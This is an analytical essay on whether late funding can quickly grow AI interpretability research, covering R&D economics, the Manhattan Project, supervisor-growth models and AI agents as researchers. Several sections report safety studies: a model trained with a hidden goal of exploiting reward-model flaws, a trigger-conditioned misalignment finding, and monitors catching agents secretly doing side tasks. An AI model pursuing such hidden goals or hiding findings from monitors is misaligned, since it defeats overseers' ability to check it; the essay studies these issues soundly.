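Research money mostly pays for people, and scientists take years to train. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used survey data and found that the pay of American scientists and engineers rose significantly when the government spent more on research. The effect was particularly strong in defence-related work, such as that of physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that standard estimates of how well such spending worked might be 30% to 50% too high, because they counted higher pay as more research.

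If the whole budget goes on pay, the amount of research time it buys changes by a factor of

(1 + b) / (1 + w)

where b is the growth in the budget and w is the growth in pay. Suppose a field's budget doubles and pay rises by 30%. The field gets 2 / 1.3, or about 1.54 times as much research time, instead of twice as much. If nobody new can join at all, pay doubles and the amount of research stays the same. Companies that receive no government money also have to pay more for the same scientists, so some of them may do less research.

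Goolsbee measured pay rather than discoveries, mostly over the short run. Higher pay should eventually attract more students, and it may persuade some experienced people to stay. His result applies best to a field that outsiders can't enter quickly.

A funder can also do damage by ending a rapid increase in spending. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The budget then stayed roughly flat and lost value to inflation. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that the rapid rise and the slowdown that followed had caused serious problems, especially for younger researchers. The share of grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about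 20% in 2006.

Grants became harder to get when the NIH had twice as much money as before, partly because more people were applying and partly because each grant commits the funder for several years. Suppose a funder has a steady budget of 100 units a year, and every grant lasts four years and costs one unit a year. The funder can start 25 new grants each year. Now suppose the budget grows by 15% a year for five years, which doubles it, and then stays constant.

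| Year | Budget | Already committed | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| First year of growth | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| Fifth year of growth | 201 | 135 | 66 |
| First flat year | 201 | 159 | 42 |

New grants fall by more than a third in the first flat year, although nobody has cut the budget. People who began training during the boom start applying at about this time. The real NIH was more complicated, and there is no similar agency that grew slowly to provide a clean comparison. Still, Freeman and Van Reenen's argument for favouring younger researchers makes sense, because research also trains the people who do it, and the young have longer to use what they learn.

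A funder could pay existing scientists to change subject instead of training new people. Kyle Myers estimated what this costs in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The NIH sometimes sets money aside for particular topics, so Myers could compare how far scientists moved from their previous work with how much money they could expect for moving. Even a small change of topic took a substantial amount of money, but the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have made up for the extra cost.

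Unlike most interpretability researchers, biomedical researchers may have a laboratory full of equipment that suits one subject. Many people have also moved into interpretability without extra pay, because they found it interesting or thought it would make AI safer. Myers's estimate therefore probably overstates the cost of attracting the first few hundred people. It may be more accurate for those who have already heard of the field and decided to work on something else.

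### A rapid build-up that worked

The Manhattan Project shows that a field can grow very quickly. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. That autumn, John Manley planned a laboratory of 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, according to MacKenzie, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000 and had designed two kinds of bomb that worked.

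Very few of these people had to learn a profession from scratch. The physics was fairly mature by the time the laboratory opened in 1943, and Robert Serber could summarise in five lectures what the new arrivals needed to know. Many of the problems required skills from other trades. The Navy's senior gun designer gave advice. While plutonium was still scarce, an entomologist and other biologists worked on it because they were used to handling tiny samples. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill turned out to be as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

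Managers also divided the work so that people could contribute without knowing how to design a bomb. Before the managers trusted the laboratory's new punched-card machines, a group of women, mostly scientists' wives, did an enormous calculation on mechanical calculators. One added, another multiplied, another cubed, and each passed her result to the next.

In the summer of 1944, the laboratory's scientists had to abandon their main plan for a plutonium bomb because the plutonium behaved differently than they had expected. They switched to a harder design that few of them knew much about, and tested it successfully a year later. The nuclear physicists struggled at first because the new design depended on how materials flow under great pressure. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert who had studied the subject long before the project existed, supplied most of the simple physical intuitions that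 helped them make progress.

Few funders could repeat these conditions. The United States was at war, the project had enormous resources, and Los Alamos had perhaps the most talented group of physicists ever assembled in one place. Anyone could also judge whether the 3,000 people there had succeeded, because the bomb would either explode or not.

### How interpretability compares

| | TEA laser, about 1971 | Nuclear weapons design, late 1980s | Interpretability, 2026 |
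|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | £500 to £2,000 | National laboratories and test sites | Little for small models, a great deal for the largest |
| Training | Visits and calls, for people who were already physicists | About five years to become useful | Months to do a supervised project, perhaps two to three years to work alone |
| Feedback | Clear as soon as someone switches the laser on | A limited number of expensive tests | Minutes for code, months for the choice of project |
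| People with related skills | Laser and plasma physicists | Physicists and several kinds of engineer | Researchers in machine learning and NLP, software engineers, physicists |

Equipment costs are a smaller obstacle in interpretability than in most sciences, but the ability to copy software exactly matters more. The TEA laser was also cheap, and physicists still could not build it from the papers. Its circuit diagram left out the position of the capacitor, whereas someone who downloads a model and the code for an experiment gets every detail that affects the result, including those the author never thought to mention. Collins's study is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to repeat a published interpretability experiment. It may be a better guide to work on the labs' private models, which outsiders cannot copy.

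Training in interpretability seems to take less time than in weapons design, though the figures for both are rough. Biotechnology is a more hopeful comparison, because graduate schools took about 15 years to make its central technique routine, and interpretability already has good tutorials after about six. But biologists were still using the same basic technique at the end of those 15 years, while interpretability researchers have changed their favourite methods several times.

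Interpretability compares worst on feedback. The laser builders could tell at once whether they had succeeded, even if they could not say why. Bomb designers had to wait for a test but could then measure the explosion. An interpretability researcher can run an experiment in minutes and get a convincing result that is wrong, as happened with the interpretability illusions. There may be no final test to expose the mistake. This makes it harder to divide the work among thousands of specialists, because somebody has to judge whether the pieces add up to a true explanation.

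The best reason to expect that interpretability could grow quickly is that so many people already know how to train and test neural networks. They outnumber the field's core, about 200 full-time equivalents in 2025, many times over. In this respect, the field is more like Los Alamos in 1943 than like Goolsbee's physicists, whose numbers were fixed in the short run. But Los Alamos could make good use of an entomologist because its scientists already knew that they had a problem with small samples. Interpretability could similarly hire engineers to run larger experiments, or statisticians to check them, once experienced researchers had decided which experiments were worth running.

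## Can AI systems replace scarce mentors or researchers?

A late funder might not need to hire all those engineers, because AI systems can now do much of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. If AI could also teach newcomers, carry out studies and judge which ones are worth doing, the shortage of experienced people would matter much less. The evidence that AI can do this work is strongest for coding and weakest for judging which studies are worth doing.

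### Tutoring and coding help

In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his MATS fellows from early that year had been strikingly better than those from six months before. He attributed much of the improvement to better language models. This was only an impression, and he may also have got better at choosing and teaching fellows.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models were bad at matching experts but fairly good at junior-level work, which makes a field easier to enter. He recommends giving a model the key papers and having it quiz the learner, because people who only read a summary can't easily tell whether they have understood. For feedback on a text, he suggests telling the model that a friend wrote it and wants brutal criticism, because models tend to flatter their users. He also gives one model's answer to another company's model and asks it to find the flaws.

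Unlike a written tutorial, an AI tutor can look at a newcomer's own graph. If the pair who repeated the study of unfamiliar names had shown their graph to a good language model, it might well have suggested testing a random direction and saved them two weeks, as their mentor did. But they would have had to ask, and people who are pleased with a result often don't. An AI tutor also can't give newcomers a job reference that employers trust.

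The best measurements of how much AI helps with coding come from studies of software developers. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. They took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they thought AI was making them faster.

By early 2026 that result was out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said newer tools probably did speed developers up, but the trial could no longer show by how much. In an update on the trial, METR (2026) quoted a developer who compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Developers who feel this way keep some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and those are probably the tasks where AI helps most.

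Asking people how much AI helps them has other problems. In a May survey report, METR (2026) warned that estimates of speed probably overstate the value of the extra work, partly because people take on tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. An interpretability researcher who makes four times as many graphs has not learned four times as much if most of the extra graphs are irrelevant to the question.

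### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a problem with a model that the organisers already know about. In early 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even where that meant exploiting the graders' flaws. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes that shouldn't contain it, because it had learned that reward models scored such recipes higher.

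Four teams of researchers then had three days to find the goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed.

In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported results from an AI agent playing the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in about 13% of its attempts. When another agent pooled findings from many attempts, the success rate rose to 42%.

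If attempts succeed independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

It is fairly easy to generate a set of answers that includes the right one, but harder to recognise it among the nine or so wrong ones. This may be one reason pooling helped less than one might hope. A human team could use cheap agents to suggest possibilities and then test the best ones itself.

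These comparisons are rough because there were only four human teams, each with several people. The models behind such agents have improved a lot since July 2025, so today's agents would probably do better. But players in the game know there is something to find, which makes it easier than a real audit in one important respect.

### Research with and without a score

Agents have since done much more ambitious work. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The score was

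gap recovered = (P − W) / (S − W)

where W is how well the weak supervisor does alone, S is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers, and P is how well it does after training by the proposed method. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but this cost only about $18,000, less than the $24,000 of computing that MATS offers a single fellow. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

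A later study by Anthropic did better on that last point. Its agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model without making the model less capable. Their best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The model also behaved more safely in a separate test of long conversations.

In both studies, the agents had a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents without such a target. Its organisers gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results. It reports that the agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs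 from their own, but the gap between the agents' engineering and their research is still striking.

Agents should be good at training a more accurate SAE or finding a direction that makes a model refuse, because they can measure each attempt. But people who improved SAEs in 2024 also had a metric to optimise, and it turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. The search that Makelov and colleagues criticised found a convincing direction even in a layer with random weights. An agent asked to maximise the effect of patching would find such directions much faster than a person could, and it might report them all as discoveries unless someone told it to test a random layer.

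### Can a model pick the next step?

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment directly. Its staff took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. They found 129 moments when the researcher took an unproductive detour. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the human's step or the model's was better.

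Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, but the earlier models' results also suggest steady improvement.

These numbers do not mean that the models had better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researchers chose badly. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the human's step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a share q of all a researcher's decisions are detours, the share of decisions on which the model would do better is roughly

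0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If one decision in five is a detour, this comes to about 29%. The model would win more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours.

Researchers would have trouble consulting the model only when they are on a detour, because someone who could recognize a detour would probably not have taken it. A newcomer who always followed the model would avoid some of their own mistakes but also give up some good decisions, and the net effect would depend on how often the newcomer went wrong. For many beginners, the model's advice is probably already better than their own judgment.

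Another weakness is that the judge had the result of the human's step but could only estimate the result of the model's, since nobody carried it out. The judge was also a Claude model assessing other Claude models, so it may have favoured them. The second set of moments was partly a check for this bias, and the 20% result shows at least that the judge did not always favour the models.

### Predicting the rest of a paper

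*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tested whether models can propose the same experiments as good researchers. It showed seven models only the main finding of each of four AI safety papers, and they proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper. Claude Opus 4.8 counted a proposal as a match only if it changed the same thing in the same way as one of the paper's own experiments. The models did not have to predict the results.

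| Paper | Hidden findings | Best model's average | Found by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 5.2 | 7 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Results varied more between papers than between models. *Conditional Misalignment* showed that a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes seems well behaved until a prompt mentions fish or the sea. The models being compared suggested the obvious next steps, such as changing the proportions of the mixture. None connected the finding to inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers include an instruction to misbehave during training so that the model behaves well without it. Five of the seven hidden findings were about that connection.

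The models' other suggestions for this paper were reasonable. One was to make the fish recipes safe and the others poisonous, to test whether the effect depended on fish. The post calls such ideas "the sort one might expect from a MATS scholar", which seems a fair description of AI judgment in mid-2026.

A commenter who had been working on a similar test pointed out that the post was wrong to say one model had memorised a paper, because the paper came out after the model did. The post's author conceded the error and ran another check, which suggested that memorisation did not explain the results. The commenter still worried about the small number of papers and thought the prompts might not have got the best performance from the models. A paper also usually has many sensible follow-ups, and the test gives a model no credit for proposing a good experiment that the authors never thought of.

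The best-scoring model in the table found about nine of the hidden experiments with 64 proposals. With four proposals per paper, no model averaged more than about three. A team using such a model would therefore have plenty of ideas but would need someone to decide which to try. Anthropic describes the same problem among its own staff, who now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

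### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these tests are small. METR tried to measure AI's effect on an entire company, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic with about two and a half full-time staff, who looked at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

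Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

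Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the underlying abilities are also becoming harder to test.

Individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Part of the improvement in models comes from using more computing power, which did not grow any faster than before. The rest comes from better methods, so these would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments that use computing. If the two matter equally,

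rate of discovery = √(research work × computing for experiments)

With the same amount of computing, doubling the rate takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten, which she called very uncertain, because the easiest discoveries come first. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra compares this to a world in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, no matter how many people it added. If she is right, AI can shorten serial research time in a way that hiring cannot. Four experiments that must run in sequence, for example, would each finish sooner.

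It is not clear that interpretability has benefited as much. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and interpretability has few such tasks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so at Anthropic it was making experienced people faster rather than replacing them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

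Faster progress also makes slow training a bigger problem. If models keep improving at twice the old rate and a newcomer takes two years to become independent, models will have advanced by then about as much as they used to in four years.

### What people learn when AI does the work

The employers MATS interviewed thought automation was raising the standard for people, because senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and juniors often accept it. They expected to need fewer juniors within two to five years to carry out technical work, the kind of job in which people have traditionally become senior.

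An experiment published by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in January 2026 suggests that delegating work to AI can interfere with learning. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster. But people who asked it about concepts learned more than those who just had it write the code. This supports Nanda's advice to use a language model only as a tutor when trying to learn.

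The experiment tested what people remembered shortly after a single task. Research taste develops over years, and AI might help researchers develop it by giving them more experience. If agents cut a project from four months to one, a researcher would find out 12 times a year, instead of three, whether they had chosen a good project. However, the researcher would only learn from these results if they had made the choice themselves and understood why it turned out as it did. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

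A newcomer who uses an agent to run experiments could still practise research judgment by first writing down which experiment to run and what result they expect. They could then compare the prediction with the outcome, much as Olah and Nanda recommend, but many more times a year. They might also do every fifth project by hand so that they can still recognise bugs. Nobody seems to have tested whether people trained this way develop good judgment sooner.

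Newcomers may also lose contact with colleagues. Another Anthropic employee said that work used to depend on small favours, such as helping someone get a script running, and that each favour now done by Claude is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Collins's laser builders learned where to put the capacitor by visiting people who had already built a laser. Someone who never needs to ask a colleague for help will miss whatever else that colleague would have mentioned while helping.

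### Who checks the results?

Anthropic has found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The same could happen in interpretability. If agents produced 100 results a week and an expert needed four hours to check each one properly, the checking would take 400 hours a week. That would occupy ten experts full time, and the field also needs those experts as mentors.

AI could also check the results, and many people already use it this way. A Claude model judged Anthropic's comparison of next steps. In the test with hidden experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the findings, hid them and graded the proposals, including its own. Automated review can catch real mistakes. Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

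But two checks are only much better than one if they fail in different places. If a person and a model each miss 20% of errors, and do so independently, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 20% still get through. Using another company's model may help less than one would expect. All seven models that tried to complete *Conditional Misalignment* missed the same five findings, although they came from two companies. (The prompt may have encouraged them to stay close to the original experiment.)

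Interpretability poses an additional problem because the checker may be the same kind of system as the model under study. If both have learned to hide something, perhaps because they share training data, the checker might leave it out of its report. A lab could use an older model it trusts more, but that model might not be able to follow what the newer one is doing. In METR's experiments with AI monitors, a monitor's ability to detect an agent secretly doing a second task depended on the relative strength of the two models.

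*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* cites a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated safety research could pass extensive human checks, indicate that a new model is safe, and still be catastrophically wrong. Developers trying to make models more capable can test a method, see whether the next model scores better, and try again, but someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model may not get a second attempt.

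Auditing games can test AI checkers before anyone relies on them. Organisers could give a model a hidden goal and have two groups of agents investigate it, one built on an ordinary model and the other on a copy with the same hidden goal. If the second group found the goal less often, labs would know not to let a model audit closely related models. Organisers could also slip known false results, such as a direction found in a layer with random weights, into the results given to human reviewers and AI checkers, and count how many each group caught.

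## Could a late surge of money quickly create equivalent researchers?

The argument for funding researchers early goes roughly like this:

1. Some of the most important skill in the field takes years to learn.
2. Few people can teach it.
3. Their students need years of practice before they can teach anyone else.
4. Extra money does little to shorten those years.
5. So money buys less skill if it arrives just before the field needs it than if it arrives several years earlier.

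A funder in a hurry might not need much of the skill that takes a long time to develop. Newcomers in Nanda's group did useful research within months, and people like them could do much of the work if an emergency mostly required running known tests on a dangerous new model. But someone would still have to choose the tests, and known tests are most likely to mislead when the model is of an unfamiliar kind.

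Mentors may also be less scarce than they seem. Kidd estimates that MATS turned down 100 or more good ones, and money for more places could quickly let them start teaching. But the estimate covers all of AI safety, and not all of these mentors could train someone to work independently.

Not all new teachers have to start as beginners. A professor who has supervised doctoral students in natural language processing (NLP) for ten years already knows how to design an experiment and how to tell a student that an idea isn't working. Such a professor might need months rather than years to learn interpretability, and machine learning has far more such supervisors than interpretability does. This is probably the strongest objection to the argument, but nobody has measured how fast these people adapt.

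Money might shorten the years it takes to develop research judgment, because it can pay for AI agents and computing that let a researcher finish projects faster. Several years' experience might fit into one if judgment depends on the number of projects someone has completed, but it might not if judgment depends on watching methods gain and lose favor across a whole field.

The conclusion also holds only if early skills are still useful when the field needs them, but skill in tuning sparse autoencoders (SAEs) quickly lost value.

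### Ord and Soares on timing

The philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* examines when work against threats to humanity's survival is most valuable. Ord argued that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Research on a distant danger may turn out to address the wrong problem, somebody else may do it anyway, or later tools may make it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

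Other kinds of work are more useful when done early. People who get an education sooner have longer to use it, and Ord thought an hour spent bringing people into a movement might produce a hundred hours of their work later. He therefore recommended building general resources first and leaving most direct research for later. He also warned that rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

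Mechanistic interpretability doesn't fit this division neatly, because people learn it by doing research. A fellow who spent 2024 improving SAEs was both doing nearsighted research and getting an education. Ord's reasoning suggests that a funder of early training should care more about how much the trainees learn from a project than about its results.

Ord was "least certain" about serial depth, his term for work that must be done in a long sequence of stages. He agreed that it was a reason to start some research early, but the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. If so, three years' notice would give a funder enough time, but one year might not.

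Ord was writing when a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so he had decades in mind. With only one to three years left, nearsightedness is a smaller problem because the danger is easier to see. But newcomers also have much less time to train successors, and training successors was Ord's best reason for recruiting them.

Soares, who divided research into serial and parallel parts, thinks serial time matters a great deal. In the note that contains his toy model, he argues that a late surge of talent and money would work only if little of the research has to happen in sequence. He is answering an imagined AI developer who is relaxed about the shortage of safety research. The developer expects the best minds, and then money, to turn to the problem once dangerous AI is close, fitting an enormous number of researcher-years into a few calendar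 years. Soares thinks some problems need a new generation of researchers, trained in a half-right framework and young enough to replace that framework. He expects a handful of years at most between the first rudimentary general AI and the point where it is too late.

A reader objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering often speeds up in wartime. The reply was that engineers can work in parallel once somebody has found the right framework, but alignment research had not reached that stage. The Manhattan Project fits this reply, since the basic physics was fairly mature before the laboratory opened.

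Some interpretability problems are defined well enough that many new researchers could work on them. Hundreds of people could look for the direction that makes a particular model refuse, because they would know what they were looking for and could tell when they had found it. But researchers still disagree about whether individual neurons have readable meanings and whether to aim for complete explanations at all. A surge of newcomers could quickly produce more evidence on these questions, though it won't help much until somebody thinks of the right experiment.

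### A model with 30 supervisors

A simple model with illustrative inputs shows how the supply of supervisors limits growth. Suppose 30 people can supervise when the money arrives, and each trains four newcomers a year to carry out a project under supervision. Assume also that a quarter of the newcomers can supervise others two years after they start, and that nobody leaves.

In the first year, the field trains 30 × 4 = 120 people. It trains another 120 in the second year, because it still has only 30 supervisors. At the start of the third year, 30 of the first group begin to supervise, so 60 supervisors train 240 people and the total reaches 480.

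| Years since the money arrived | People trained | People able to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 30 |
| 2 | 240 | 60 |
| 3 | 480 | 90 |
| 5 | 1,440 | 240 |

The number of people teaching each year is 30, 30, 60, 90 and 150, which is the Fibonacci sequence multiplied by 30. In the long run, this number grows by about 62% a year. A funder with one year's notice could match the five-year total only if each original supervisor took 48 people.

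The difference is even larger if one counts the work people do before the deadline. If everyone who can supervise counts as an independent researcher, three years' notice would add 30 of them for the last year, or 30 person-years of independent work. Five years' notice would add 210 person-years, seven times as much, although some of that time would go to supervising others.

Nanda takes about 16 new fellows a year. If all 30 supervisors did the same, they would train 480 people in the first year alone, as many as the original model produces in three. In general, if S is the number of supervisors at the start, c the number of trainees each takes per year, and r the share who can supervise after two years, the three-year total is

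people trained = S × c × (3 + r × c)

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change to the model | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 480 |
| 60 supervisors at the start | 240 | 960 |
| Eight trainees each | 240 | 1,200 |
| Half of trainees can supervise | 120 | 600 |
| Trainees can supervise after one year | 120 | 840 |

Over three years, the number of trainees per supervisor matters most, because new supervisors also take on more trainees. In the first year, it matters exactly as much as the number of supervisors, and how fast trainees mature makes no difference.

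But a supervisor who takes more trainees probably produces a smaller share of future supervisors. Suppose each supervisor takes 16 trainees, each trainee gets a quarter as much attention, and the share who can later supervise falls from one in four to one in 16. The field would still train 480 people in the first year, but only 30 of them would become supervisors, the same number as when it trained 120. Large groups might therefore solve a shortage of project researchers without easing the shortage of independent ones.

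Most mentors train closer to four people a year than 16. MATS had 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026 and now runs three cohorts a year, so at that ratio a mentor who took part in all three would train between three and four people.

The model also overestimates growth because it assumes that people stop needing help after a year. If each person in their second year took half as much of a supervisor's time as a beginner does, the field would train 180 people in two years and 390 in three. The 30 supervisors would also have trained some of these people without the new money, so the funder can take credit only for the rest.

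### What else the money could buy

The model assumes every newcomer is a beginner, but a funder could recruit people who already have judgment. Suppose 30 of the 120 first-year places went to experienced researchers from NLP, neuroscience or other parts of machine learning, and all of them could supervise by the second year. The number of supervisors would double a year sooner, and the three-year total would rise from 480 to about 690. The first-year total would stay at 120, because the recruits would have to learn from the same 30 supervisors.

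Research managers could help sooner. If they took over enough planning and encouragement that each supervisor could take six trainees instead of four, the field would train 180 people in the first year and 810 in three years. Engineers could free senior researchers from maintaining software, which would help even if the engineers never learned to choose experiments. Extra computing power would let people run larger experiments and wait less for results.

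Higher pay might keep people from leaving or bring back some who have left. New money could also fund jobs for MATS alumni still looking for work in AI safety. A late funder should probably start with these people, because supervisors have already spent time training them.

AI labour could change the model most. New copies of an AI system start with the same abilities and can share code and experiment logs, as Trammell points out, so they don't need years of education. A funder could in effect hire thousands of identical project researchers overnight. In Trammell's model, however, research goes only as fast as the scarcer of two inputs allows:

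effective research = the smaller of L and P

L is the amount of research labour, and P is the amount that people and tools can usefully divide, coordinate and recombine. Ten thousand agents would make L very large, but P might hardly change if the same 30 people still had to decide what the agents should investigate and which results to believe. Identical agents also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

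### What a surge would cost

Supervisors would also have to select the trainees. Nanda tries out about four candidates for each place, so 120 places would mean 480 candidates. If each candidate took two hours of a supervisor's time (a guess), selection would take 960 hours, or 32 for each of the 30 supervisors. That is almost as long as the 36 hours each supervisor would spend meeting four trainees over a 12-week project, on Nanda's schedule of 90 minutes a week with each pair.

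Hiring experienced people can take even longer. One senior professional who tried to move into AI safety described a hiring process with eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. With one year's notice, a process like that would leave four months for the work.

A funder in a hurry could be less selective. MATS could double its places and still turn away almost nine in ten applicants. Because it can barely tell its top candidates apart, doubling might lower the quality of those admitted only slightly. Expanding tenfold from the same pool would mean accepting more than half of the applicants, many of whom would need much more help.

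Newcomers who arrive together also tend to pick the same subjects. If a lot of money had arrived in 2024, much of it would probably have paid for improvements to SAEs. So many interpretability papers are unreliable that an independent repetition can be valuable. Trammell's view that two teams who make the same discovery are hardly more useful than one is therefore too harsh for this field, but the tenth team to repeat a study would probably still add very little.

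Money can even reduce the number of supervisors. Experienced researchers whose shares have made them rich may retire, start companies or become donors. Some will fund good research, but once they leave, they will no longer meet trainees every week.

### The money that arrived in 2025 and 2026

The largest investments aimed specifically at interpretability went to people who were already experts. The start-up Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, less than a year after it was founded, from investors including Anthropic. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, its team came from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and included founders of the field. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

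McAleese had counted 29 full-time equivalents at Goodfire in September 2025, so the second round alone came to about $5 million for each of them. Besides research on how language models work, the money was for a commercial platform and research on biological models, one of which led Goodfire to a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease. The Information reported that OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation, but the staff can't have gained four times as much experience in the meantime.

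Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. In October 2025, before the biggest sums appeared, it called for more funders in the area because it held a large share of the philanthropic money and wanted others to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Anthropic's seven co-founders had already promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued that promise at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation. That is nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away.

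The amount of money available grew again in November 2026, when Anthropic went public. It offered about 956 million new shares at $83 each, worth roughly $79 billion, and existing shareholders offered another $2 billion's worth (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the cash therefore went to Anthropic, which already has one of the field's largest teams and can start hiring before any donor gives money.

The possible donations are larger still. The founders' promised donations are worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the company's opening valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company also matches gifts of shares from its approximately 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires.

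Interpretability would need very little of this money. A rough guess is that a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including salary, computing and office space. At that rate, one per cent of the founders' promise, spread over ten years, would pay for about 220 people, slightly more than the core of the field had in 2025. At MATS's rates, stipends and computing for the 120 trainees in the model's first year would cost about $5 million.

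None of the promised money is certain to go to interpretability. Charities for global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and Anthropic's employees already give to political candidates who support AI safety regulation. David Callahan, who edits the magazine Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little or nothing at first, partly because they are busy. Transformer also recalled the FTX Future Fund, which promised grants to many non-profits before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022. Gifts from Anthropic's employees are more secure because the company has real customers and revenue, but the value of those gifts still depends on its share price.

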